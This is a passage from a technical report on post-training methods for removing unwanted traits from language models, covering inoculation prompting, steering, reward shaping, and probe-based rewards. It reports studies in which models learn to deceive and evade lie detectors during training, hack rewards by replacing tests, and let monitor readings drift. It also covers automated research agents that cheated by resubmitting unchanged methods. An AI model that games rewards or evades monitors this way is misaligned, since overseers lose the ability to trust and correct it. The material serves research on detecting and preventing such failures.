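The correction also has to be the right size and apply to the right answers. Subtracting 1.4 would push the flattering answer down to 20%. An answer that praises a user for being right would drop just as far if a detector mistook the praise for flattery and subtracted 0.7 that the reward had never added. *Anatomy of Post-Training* treats the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts, so that a developer can subtract one without changing the others. That works only if the concepts are independent. The formula also describes an ideal result, which a real training run with limited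 data only approximates.

### Filtering the data

The most direct way to remove the 0.7 is to take out the examples that produce it, so that flattery no longer predicts which answer is preferred in the data. A ranking like Xiao and Aranguri's can give the developer a list of these examples. Filtering loses little if the faulty examples are few and the model would learn nothing else of value from them.

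Removing bad examples does much more harm when those examples also contain good content. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, give the example of well-documented code that contains a security flaw. They built six datasets of this kind for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. In one, the wanted trait was answering in French and the unwanted trait was writing in capitals. Only 5% of the examples were clean, meaning they showed the wanted trait alone. Models trained on just this 5% learned much less of the wanted trait than models trained on 20 times as many clean examples. Training for longer on the small set helped, but in some cases many of the answers became too poor to score.

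A developer can sometimes avoid this loss by filtering out individual tokens and training on the rest of each answer. This requires a detector that works word by word and a trait confined to particular words.

Filtering also leaves behind whatever the search misses, as it did with the fan fiction in Dolci. It can only prevent training from adding to a trait, so it will not reduce flattery the model had already learned.

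### Asking for the trait during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the mixed examples but adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "flatter the user". The developer removes the instruction after training. Because the instruction already prompts the flattery, training puts less pressure on the model to flatter users in general.

In the derivation in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, training on the same answers with an added instruction $s$ has the effect of subtracting

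$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x, s)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

from the reward. In the example with two answers, an instruction that multiplied the odds of the flattering answer by 4.06 would cancel the 0.7 exactly. This assumes that whatever the model learns with the instruction present carries over unchanged when the instruction is gone.

The developer needs only a prompt that reliably brings out the trait, not a detector or access to the activations. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts that elicit the trait more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. A developer can therefore compare candidate prompts on the untrained model instead of doing a training run for each. The method has also worked at scale. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to exploit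 flaws in their reward, and inoculation prompting reduced the resulting broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90%.

Inoculation prompting works badly when no prompt can bring out the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases: a cipher the model had never learned, hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write, and sycophancy in a model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Inoculation prompting was among the least effective methods in these tests. They got better results with an inoculation adapter, a small set of extra weights that they first trained to produce the trait, then attached while the model learned the main task, and finally removed. Across nine tests, adapters appeared to give the best balance between keeping wanted traits and suppressing unwanted ones, but the margins of error were too wide to establish by how much.

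An inoculated model may also still have the trait. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code, which can make a model malicious in general. The training prompts told the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The trained models behaved normally without a special prompt, so a test that used only ordinary prompts would have missed the trait. The malicious behaviour came back when the prompt said "You are evil" and, to some extent, when it merely mentioned writing secure code.

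To reduce the problem, Dymkiewicz and colleagues kept the instruction on all the mixed examples but paired their clean 5% with a variety of ordinary prompts, repeating the clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training run. Compared with adding the instruction to every example, this reduced the unwanted trait under unrelated prompts in all six datasets and, on average, preserved more of the wanted trait. Treating mixed examples as clean by mistake made the unwanted trait substantially more common, while treating clean examples as mixed did little harm. When a developer is unsure about an example, it is therefore safer to treat it as mixed.

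### Steering during training

A developer who has a direction for flattery can add it to the activations during training and remove it afterwards. Although this steers the model towards the trait it should not learn, it leaves less for training to change because, as with the prompt, the added direction already makes flattering answers likely.

For DPO, *Anatomy of Post-Training* adds a term to the loss:

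$$-\log\sigma(m + a),$$

where $m$ is the usual DPO margin and $a$ measures how much more the steering favours the preferred answer than the rejected one. The strength with which a pair pushes on the margin is $1-\sigma(m+a)$. At the start of training $m$ is zero, so an ordinary pair pushes with a strength of 0.5. If steering alone gives $a = 1.4$, the strength falls to 0.2, and the pair does much less to make the model flatter. The same loss works for inoculation prompting, with $a$ measured from the prompt instead.

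The direction has to control the behaviour as well as predict it, which the developer can check with a steering test. Steering also requires changes to the training software, which has to shift the activations at a particular layer on every pass. *Anatomy of Post-Training* reports that changing the data or the loss disrupts a standard training set-up less than steering does.

DPO on Dolci had weakened the model's refusals, and the researchers' first attempt to strengthen them with steering went wrong. They steered while the model trained on the preferred answers. After training, the refusal direction influenced the model less than before, and recomputing it from the trained model only partly restored its effect. They attribute this to the model learning a way around the steering, because the data still favoured compliance. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers, where the data was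 discouraging refusals, worked better.

### Subtracting a score from the reward

With reward shaping, the developer scores each answer for the unwanted concept and subtracts the score directly:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y),$$

where $s$ is the score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. The score can come from a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder feature or a difference of means. For DPO, which has no explicit reward, the developer applies the correction to the likelihood ratios that take its place.

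In tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. The researchers dropped inoculation prompting from this comparison because it gave no consistent improvement. This may be because models trained to refuse harmful requests ignore a prompt that tells them to comply, as happened with hate speech in the experiments by Riché and colleagues.

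Because the developer chooses $\lambda$, reward shaping can push a behaviour further than the data alone would. The same method can encourage a trait if the developer adds the score instead of subtracting it. When the researchers used it to make a model more playful, playfulness rose steadily with $\lambda$, but general ability fell roughly in proportion. The developer therefore has to try several values of $\lambda$ in separate training runs and test general ability for each. The correction is also limited by the quality of the detector, and training against a detector has its own risks.

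### Tests with planted traits

To compare the four interventions on faults with a known cause, *Anatomy of Post-Training* planted five traits in training data for Llama-3.1-8B. The traits were frequent mentions of goblins, cheerfulness, avoidance of taking sides, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 13,680 new preference pairs, about 5% of the dataset. The preferred answer in each pair showed the trait, and the rejected answer was neutral.

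The researchers also rewrote about 87,000 demonstrations, again about 5%, because preference training has little effect on a trait the model almost never shows. The alternative was to lower $\beta$ and train more aggressively, which damaged general ability. Both points follow from the formula, in which training multiplies an answer's existing probability, and a smaller $\beta$ multiplies it by more.

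The planted data had a large effect. The model that learned the goblin trait mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions. When asked for a short program, the model that learned formality began its answer with "Indubitably". After the researchers repeated the training with reward shaping, the model began its answer to the same request with "Certainly!"

All four interventions reduced the traits substantially, but token filtering was less reliable than the others. It worked on goblins, which depend on particular words. It worked less well on the broader traits, probably because an answer can still be formal or overconfident when training skips its most obvious words. The researchers did not test filtering whole examples. Since they knew exactly which examples they had planted, removing them would have meant training on the original data.

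These tests were easier than repairing an accidental fault. The same model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote both the planted answers and the examples used to find each trait's direction. On 200 new prompts, the directions detected the traits with AUROCs between 0.97 and 1.00. A developer would have to find an accidental fault first, and would rarely have such an accurate detector for it. The tests show that the interventions can work when the developer knows the trait, can detect it reliably and has plenty of examples.

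### Overlapping concepts and small clusters

Dolci's own faults were harder to correct. After DPO, the model used more bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. The researchers tried to reduce one of these at a time and checked the effect on the other four. Token filtering and reward shaping did best overall, which fits the earlier results, because formatting depends on particular tokens. But every method also changed formatting it was not aimed at. A linear probe trained on one kind of formatting behaved like a general formatting detector. Sparse autoencoder features kept the change closer to its target but reduced formatting less, probably because each feature covered only some uses of a given kind of formatting, such as bold text.

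This side effect is harmless if the developer wants plainer answers anyway. It would matter more for sycophancy, where an overly broad correction could also remove politeness and justified agreement.

The interventions did worst on behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt. The researchers tried to prevent four of these, including the invented links on sensitive topics and the flattery in answers to odd physics questions. They reported only the most successful intervention for each behaviour, so a developer should expect somewhat weaker results. All four behaviours became less common on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. Goodfire says that the model still invented more links than it had before DPO, and expects that fixing the problem fully will require other methods, such as rewriting some of the data.

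The researchers attribute this result to overlap between concepts. Physics flattery combines a subject, a type of question and a tone, and a general flattery detector cannot isolate the combination. They also found few clearly sycophantic answers in Dolci outside the physics cluster. When they applied reward shaping to sycophancy in general, it fell only to its level before DPO, which was already high. Raising $\lambda$ further lowered general ability without reducing sycophancy. Cancelling a reward for flattery in the formula changes little if Dolci contributed little of the model's flattery.

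### Why blocking a concept may not last

Steering failed on refusals because the training data still favoured the behaviour the researchers wanted to prevent. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues more generally that an intervention will hold up better if the model can do well on the training data without learning the unwanted behaviour.

The essay's example is a set of mathematics answers written in the style of a pirate. The developer wants the model to learn the mathematics but not the style. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. According to Goodfire, even if the developer finds the direction for pirate speech and removes it from every adjustment, the model eventually learns to represent pirate speech in some other way. This is because the answers still contain pirate words, and predicting them better still lowers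 the loss.

Using a prompt or a steering direction to make pirate words likely during training avoids this conflict. Most of the remaining loss then comes from the mathematics, and the model can reduce it without adopting the style. Filtering out the pirate words also avoids the conflict, because training no longer rewards predicting them.

The essay gives no measurements for the pirate example, but Riché and colleagues provide some independent support. They found that attaching an inoculation adapter lowered the loss at the start of training, as the argument predicts. On average across their nine tests, inoculation prompting and steering towards the unwanted trait also gave a better balance than removing the concept from the activations. But the results varied widely, and removal did slightly better than inoculation prompting on the traits that no prompt could bring out.

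These experiments measured models at the end of a single training run, so they don't show how well the effects of any intervention last through further training. Giving a model another way to fit the data can also make the unwanted behaviour depend on the prompt without removing it, as with the inoculated models that turned malicious when told they were evil.

### Selecting a change by repeated trial

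A developer can also skip the search for a cause, try many changes and keep the one that scores best. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). The study covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, all of which researchers can already measure with public benchmarks. The title of another version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), therefore describes the study's scope better.

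For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents used one another's scores to plan their next attempts. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark data, and a monitor checked their code before each run.

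On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}.$$

A model that improved from 60% to 90% would have closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. The scoring program rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For each failure, the researchers also hid one benchmark from the agents.

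Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods and tested the chosen ones with Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The chosen methods improved behaviour in almost every comparison and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

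The winning scores are still too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and random error moved each score by about 3 percentage points, the highest score would on average be about 8 points too high. The hidden benchmark and the Petri tests are therefore better evidence than the winning scores. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded them all. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

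The comparison with people is also uneven. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed an average of 20%. But the agents' figure averages the best methods from long searches, while the researchers' figure averages single attempts that nobody could revise. Anthropic also says the best automated method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller difference. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the results as a direct comparison.

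Trial and diagnosis can be used together. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Anthropic says the agents used steering to produce cleaner answers for this training. They steered the model only while it generated the answers, not while it trained on them.

In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Petri no longer served as an independent test, because the agents were trying to improve the Petri score itself. The early version had also received some training with alignment data before the experiment.

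Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the methods may have damaged abilities that the researchers did not measure. The larger limitation is that agents can only improve what somebody has measured. Agents working from general sycophancy benchmarks, for example, would have missed the flattery in physics answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Fixed benchmarks reduce that risk for familiar failures, but not for failures that have no benchmark.

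### Matching the change to the evidence

The best choice depends on what the developer knows about the fault, and a developer with several kinds of evidence can combine methods.

| What the developer has | Change to try | Main cost | When it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of faulty examples, confirmed by retraining | Remove or relabel them | Loses good content in the same examples | Similar examples remain elsewhere |
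| A trait confined to particular words | Filter those tokens | Needs a word-by-word detector | The trait runs through the whole answer |
| A prompt that reliably brings out the trait | Add the prompt during training | Needs extra tests under many prompts | The model refuses or can't produce the trait, or related prompts bring it back |
| Mixed data and a few examples known to be clean | Add the prompt to the mixed examples and repeat the clean ones under ordinary prompts | Takes careful sorting | Mixed examples get into the clean set |
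| Examples of a trait that no prompt brings out | Train a removable adapter on the trait | Requires an extra training run | The adapter also suppresses wanted traits |
| A direction that changes the behaviour in steering tests | Steer towards the trait during training | Requires changes to the training software | The data still favours the behaviour and the model learns a way around the steering |
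| A detector that works on new answers | Subtract its score from the reward | Takes several runs to set $\lambda$ | The detector also responds to related concepts, or the data contains little of the trait |
| Several good benchmarks but no known cause | Try many methods and check the winner on hidden tests | Takes many training runs | The failure has no benchmark, or the winner was lucky |

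## Using a probe to label or reward answers

A developer can subtract a probe's score from the reward, and training can treat that score as a fixed number for each finished answer. A developer can also use a probe to help label the preference data before training starts. Neither method passes gradients through the probe. If gradients did pass through it, training could lower an answer's score without changing its text. The model can still learn to write bad answers that the probe misjudges, and its activations can still change in ways that make the probe less accurate.

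### Reading the trained model or a fixed copy

Suppose a developer rewards answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with the probe's score $s$. If the probe reads the model in training, whose weights are $\theta$, the average reward is $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[s_\theta(x,y)]$. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, has two parts:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla s_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

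The gradient of a probe's expected score has two parts. The first makes high-scoring answers more probable, and the second changes the activations so that the same answer scores higher. A developer who treats the score as a fixed number keeps only the first part. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that even then, the probe's readings change. Each update changes the weights, which determine both what the model writes and the activations that the probe reads.

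A developer can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the model from before training. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses such a copy to score written reasoning. The trained model writes the text, the copy processes it, and the probe reads the copy's activations. The score then depends only on the text, and the second part of the gradient is zero. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write new tasks, uses this design so that the model cannot raise its reward by shifting its own activations. It also warns that even an accurate probe can be useless as a reward if it gives nearly the same score to everything the model currently writes, because reinforcement learning works by comparing better and worse answers.

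The copy takes up memory, and every answer requires an extra pass through it. It also doesn't fix the probe's existing mistakes. If a flattery probe misses compliments phrased as questions, the model being trained can learn to phrase its compliments that way.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a fixed copy of the model to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards. Penalising hallucinations directly takes a lot of work, because somebody has to look up each claim. The researchers therefore had a large set of claims checked in advance and trained probes to predict the results.

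They collected detailed answers from Gemma-3-12B to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out nearly 5 million claims and checked them by web search. It judged 65% of them supported and 23% unsupported, and could not settle the rest. The training procedure then had four steps:

1. A probe locates the parts of an answer that make a checkable claim.
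2. Another probe estimates the probability that each claim is false, and flags claims that score at least 0.7. Its AUROC on validation data was 0.94.
3. In a separate context, Gemma looks at the flagged claim again, decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage doing so.
4. One probe scores corrections and another scores retractions. Training makes the high-scoring passages more probable.

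All four probes read the activations of the original Gemma during training, not those of the model being trained.

The untrained model did badly at the third step. It kept 39% of the claims that Gemini had judged false, and only 15% of its attempted corrections succeeded. Retractions are easier, since the model only has to withdraw the claim, and 69% of them succeeded. To stop the model from retracting everything, the researchers made retractions worth less:

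$$r_{\text{correct}} = p_c, \qquad r_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,(p_r - \lambda),$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the probes' estimates that the passage succeeds. They limited $p_c$ and $p_r-\lambda$ to the range from 0.1 to 0.95. The quantity $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the total. With $\lambda$ at zero, a retraction with an estimated 90% chance of success earns 0.585, about as much as a correction with a 59% chance. The original Gemma also checks each passage as a judge. Unreadable passages earn −0.2 and vague ones earn nothing.

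Keeping a flagged claim also earns no reward, even if the claim is true and the probe flagged it by mistake. Gemma kept about 37% of these true claims before training and almost none afterwards. It had learned to abandon claims whenever the probe flagged them, as the reward encouraged.

### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that their method reduced hallucinations by 58% when the trained model was used together with the probes. In the test on 999 new questions, the model wrote 32 candidate passages for each flagged claim. Software chose the most common action and then the passage that the probe scored highest, and inserted it into the answer before the model continued. The paper also reports how much each part contributed, averaged over three training runs.

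| Set-up | False claims per answer | Reduction added |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model without the probes | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with corrections placed in the answer as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, counting the claims that the corrections resolve or spoil | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the 10 points would remain if a developer released the trained model without the probes. They are still notable because training rewarded the model for its corrections, not its first drafts. The number of claims per answer hardly changed, so the model did not simply become less specific.

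The 35 points come from the effect of a correction on the text that follows it. After withdrawing a false date, a model does not build an argument on it, and having its own corrections in the context may make it more cautious in general. Much of this effect doesn't require training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that inserting corrections from the untrained model already gave a 24.9% reduction in this category.

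The direct effect accounts for the last 13 points. In an average answer, the corrections and retractions resolved 3.1 false claims but wrongly challenged 0.9 true ones, and the paper counts these wrong challenges against the method.

Using the probes and inserted corrections without training gave a total reduction of about 31%. Writing 32 candidates instead of one added just over one percentage point, so training accounts for most of the rise from 31% to 58%. Ordinary supervised training on the same labelled corrections and retractions gave a 39% reduction, though in a single run.

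Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and graded the final answers, using the same instructions, a weakness that is hard to avoid with this design. If Gemini regularly accepts a certain kind of false correction, the probes will learn to reward it and the evaluation will count it as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. The flagging probe also missed 44% of the false claims. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted the rest of the text, with the model repeatedly withdrawing what it had just said. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little, and the largest change was a two-point drop on a test of general knowledge.

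### What the probes cost

Each training step needed 32,768 scores. At $35 per thousand web searches, using Gemini for the first 300 steps would have cost at least

$$32{,}768 \times 300 \times \$0.035 = \$344{,}064.$$

The probes needed 128 graphics processors for 12.43 hours. At $2.40 an hour each, that cost $3,818, which is 90 times cheaper. Goodfire gives a lower figure of about $2,500 for about 360 steps and does not explain the difference.

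This comparison omits the cost of Gemini's labels. Gemini checked the claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions, for a total of roughly 1.7 million requests. At the same price per request, the labels would cost about $58,000, which would reduce the saving for a single training run to five- or sixfold. A developer can reuse the labels, so the saving grows with every further run on the same model. But Gemini's direct judgements are more accurate than the probes' predictions of them, so training on them might have taken fewer steps.

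Asking Gemma to rate its own corrections in words would also avoid the cost of Gemini, but it works less well than using the probes. When the researchers drew 256 candidates for each flagged claim from the untrained model, choosing with the probes resolved 34% of the claims that were actually false, compared with 22% when choosing by Gemma's written ratings. An earlier attempt to train on those ratings made the model hallucinate more. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about its mistakes that its written ratings don't reflect.

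### A lie detector in the labelling step

In the hallucination experiment, the model gained nothing from a false correction unless the probe made a mistake. Human raters, by contrast, may prefer a lie to an unwelcome truth if they fail to recognise the lie. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested whether a detector can compensate for such raters.

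The researchers built a dataset of 65,000 examples. Each has a prompt with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. According to the background facts, the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer reports this and the deceptive one denies it.

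Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to train a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probe had an AUROC of 0.993. They then simulated a cheap rater, who prefers a lie to the truth, and an expensive rater, who always recognises and rejects lies. The expensive rater sees only the answers that the probe flags, so an undetected lie gets a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the probe flags a truthful answer, the expensive rater reviews it but its reward does not change.

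To turn the rewards into preference pairs, they made the choice between the two answers random, with

$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}.$$

For an undetected lie this gives $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73%, which matches the paper. For a detected lie it gives $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{1})$, or about 12%, but the figure in the paper is 5%. Getting 5% would require a gap of 3 between the rewards, which is the gap between an undetected and a detected lie. The error may therefore come from subtracting the wrong pair of rewards.

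The slip affects the baseline for judging the measured deception rates, but not the rates themselves. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the lie wins in $0.73(1-t) + 0.12t$ of the pairs. At a detection rate of 80%, that is 24% of pairs, compared with 19% if detected lies won 5% of the time instead of 12%.

### When lying pays

A model that lies in every answer, without regard to the detector, can expect a reward of

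$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t.$$

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, while indiscriminate lying gets $2-3t$ on average, where $t$ is the fraction of lies the detector catches. Lying gets more reward than telling the truth only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. At a detection rate of 70%, lying would get −0.1 on average.

The same calculation shows why a developer might want the detector. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie, and the developer trains a weaker detector on 300 lies. It catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of truthful answers. For 120,000 answers, training and using it takes about 18,000 expensive reviews. If the developer spent those reviews on random answers, they would catch only 15% of lies, and a lie would earn 1.55 on average, compared with −0.4 with the detector.

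However, the calculation assumes that the detector catches the trained model's lies as often as it catches the lies in the dataset. If training leads the model to tell lies that the detector catches at a lower rate $u$, the average reward for those lies is $2-3u$. If the detector never catches them, each lie earns 2, however well the detector does on the original data. Lowering the reward for a detected lie from −1 to −4 would reduce the break-even detection rate from a third to a sixth, but it wouldn't solve this problem because an undetected lie would still earn twice as much as the truth.

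### Exploration, accuracy and the KL penalty

Cundy and Gleave trained some models on these preferences with DPO and others with GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Here, the scores came from a reward model trained to imitate the labelled preferences. Methods like GRPO are called on-policy because the model learns from its own answers.

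| Training | Share of lies the detector caught in labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly to over 85% once the detection rate fell below about 75%, although this threshold varied between experiments. The threshold is far above the break-even detection rate of a third, so these models were not lying indiscriminately. Nearly all their lies escaped the detector used in training. With DPO, deception rose gradually as detection got worse and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. A deception rate near 25% is no better than the original model's, but deception stayed below 10% when the detection rate was about 90%.

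Cundy and Gleave attribute most of this gap to exploration, the variety of answers a model tries during training. In GRPO, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt and learned which ones the reward model scored highly, so it could learn what distinguished rewarded lies from punished ones. DPO gave the model one truthful and one deceptive answer to each prompt. The model could learn that lies were sometimes preferred, but it had little chance to learn which lies escaped detection.

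Detector accuracy matters for a similar reason. A detector that catches nearly every lie leaves the reward model few examples from which to learn the detector's weaknesses. Cundy and Gleave tested this with a more capable reward model, trained on the actual rewards of 2, 1 and −1. At a detection rate of 70%, it identified about 55% of the undetected lies, and the trained model was deceptive about 90% of the time. At 88%, it identified about 35%, and deception fell to around 25%. The more capable reward model also needed a better detector before training produced an honest model. This is a concern for larger models, which may need fewer examples to find a detector's weaknesses. But detectors also improve with model size, from an AUROC of 0.981 at 1 billion weights to 0.995 at 70 billion. In training runs on models with 1 to 8 billion weights, neither effect was clearly stronger.

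Setting a detector to raise fewer false alarms also makes it miss more lies. The detector caught about 91% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%, but only about 68% at 0.1%. A 68% detection rate is low enough for GRPO to produce mostly deceptive models. A developer who lowers the false positive rate to review a tenth as many truthful answers could therefore make a safe training run unsafe.

The KL penalty can limit the damage only if the reference model is honest. Even then, a small $\beta$ hardly restrains a lie that earns a high reward, just as it hardly restrained the flattering answer in the previous section. In the experiments with a detection rate near 70%, deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. When $\beta$ was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and they became increasingly formulaic. At a detection rate near 90%, $\beta$ made much less difference, because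 the reward model had learned little about which lies escaped detection.

Cundy and Gleave also tried to avoid the expensive reviews by giving every flagged answer −1, including truthful ones. If the false positive rate is $f$, a truthful answer then earns $1-2f$ on average. In a typical case this would save about 48,600 reviews. In preliminary results, most models were still honest at detection rates of 80% to 90%, but one lied much more at 95%. Cundy and Gleave suspect that the punished truthful answers gave the reward model extra information about how the detector worked.

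The exact thresholds will not carry over to other settings. Half the answers in the dataset were lies, the raters were simulated, and the detector's training examples came from the same source as the answers it labelled. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, methods with little exploration, a strong KL penalty and a monitor that is not used for labelling.

### When the readings change

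Cundy and Gleave's detector scored the dataset using the original model's activations, before preference training began. The GRPO models therefore could not have increased their reward by shifting their own activations. They evaded the detector through the text they wrote, so running the detector on a fixed copy of the original model does not protect against this kind of evasion.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports both kinds of evasion in one experiment. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw that let the model pass by replacing the tests instead of solving the problem. They monitored the model with a probe during training and reduced the reward whenever the probe flagged an answer. Most runs still ended in cheating, even though no gradient passed through the probe.

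To find out why, they ran the same answers through the original and the trained model and compared the probe's scores. Early in training, the probe missed cheating that it also missed when reading the original model's activations. Later, when cheating was already dominant, the probe's score for the same text was on average 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the trained model's activations than on the original's. Running the probe on a fixed copy of the model would have kept this shift from affecting the reward, but the cheating was already established before the shift.

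Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors that were 70% and 90% accurate worked at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy. Random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn, so the detection rate stays the same throughout training and a break-even calculation remains valid. With the 90% monitor, cheating had an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. A real monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

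The readings changed much less in the hallucination experiment. When Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose among the trained model's corrections, they resolved 55.3% of the correctly flagged claims with readings from the trained model and 55.5% with readings from the original. Fel and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, report that the original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through it. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could change their result. Their experiment and Wong's differ in model, task and reward, as well as in which model's activations the probe read, so comparing them does not show how much the fixed copy contributed.

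A probe's readings can shift even when the model behaves well. Wong and colleagues built a better probe using examples of cheating from three earlier runs. It suppressed cheating when they repeated those runs and in seven new ones. The probe's scores for the same text did not change in the repeated runs, but in the new runs they fell by 0.32, more than with the probe that had failed.

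## Training directly against a probe, and checking the model afterwards

A developer can also let gradients pass through the probe. Training then uses the part of the gradient that reward methods leave out, which changes the activations so that the same text gets a lower score. This signal is far more detailed than a reward because it specifies how the activations should change for every token. But it also means training can easily lower the score without improving the model's behaviour.

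*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, examined when training takes this shortcut. The researchers trained two models to be less harmful and a third to be more honest. The training signal came entirely from the probes, apart from a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

### Pushing activations across a boundary

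The simplest probe in the study scores each token with $z = w\cdot h + b$. A positive score marks the token as harmful or dishonest, so the boundary lies at zero. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max\left(0,\; 1 + z(h_t)\right),$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens in answers that the model has just written. A token with a score of 2 costs 3, and a token exactly on the boundary costs 1. The cost reaches zero at a score of −1, so training pushes each token past the boundary by a margin and then leaves it alone. Until then, the gradient with respect to the activation is a multiple of $w$, and each step pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

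The loss treats the words of the answer as fixed. Behaviour can change because later layers use the altered activations to choose the next word, but the loss does not specify which word would be better.

A KL term limits how far the model drifts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} + \beta\sum_v p_{\text{base}}(v)\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(v)}{p_\theta(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $p_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's probability for the next token and $p_\theta$ is the current one. Suppose the original model gave one word a probability of 80% and another 20%, and training has changed this to 40% and 60%. The sum is then 0.33. It adds 1.3 to the loss with a $\beta$ of 4 and 5.4 with a $\beta$ of 16, the two values in the study. The researchers averaged this term over answers to ordinary, harmless instructions. It therefore protects the model's general ability but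 places no direct limit on its answers to harmful requests.

Shifting every activation by the same amount is enough to bring the probe loss to zero:

$$h' = h - c\,w \quad\Rightarrow\quad z' = z - c\,\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Suppose harmful tokens score 1 and harmless ones score −1. Lowering every score by 2 moves them to −1 and −3, and the loss disappears. The groups are still 2 apart, so a new probe with its boundary at −2 would separate them perfectly. The model may also keep writing the same harmful answers, since later layers can adjust to a constant shift.

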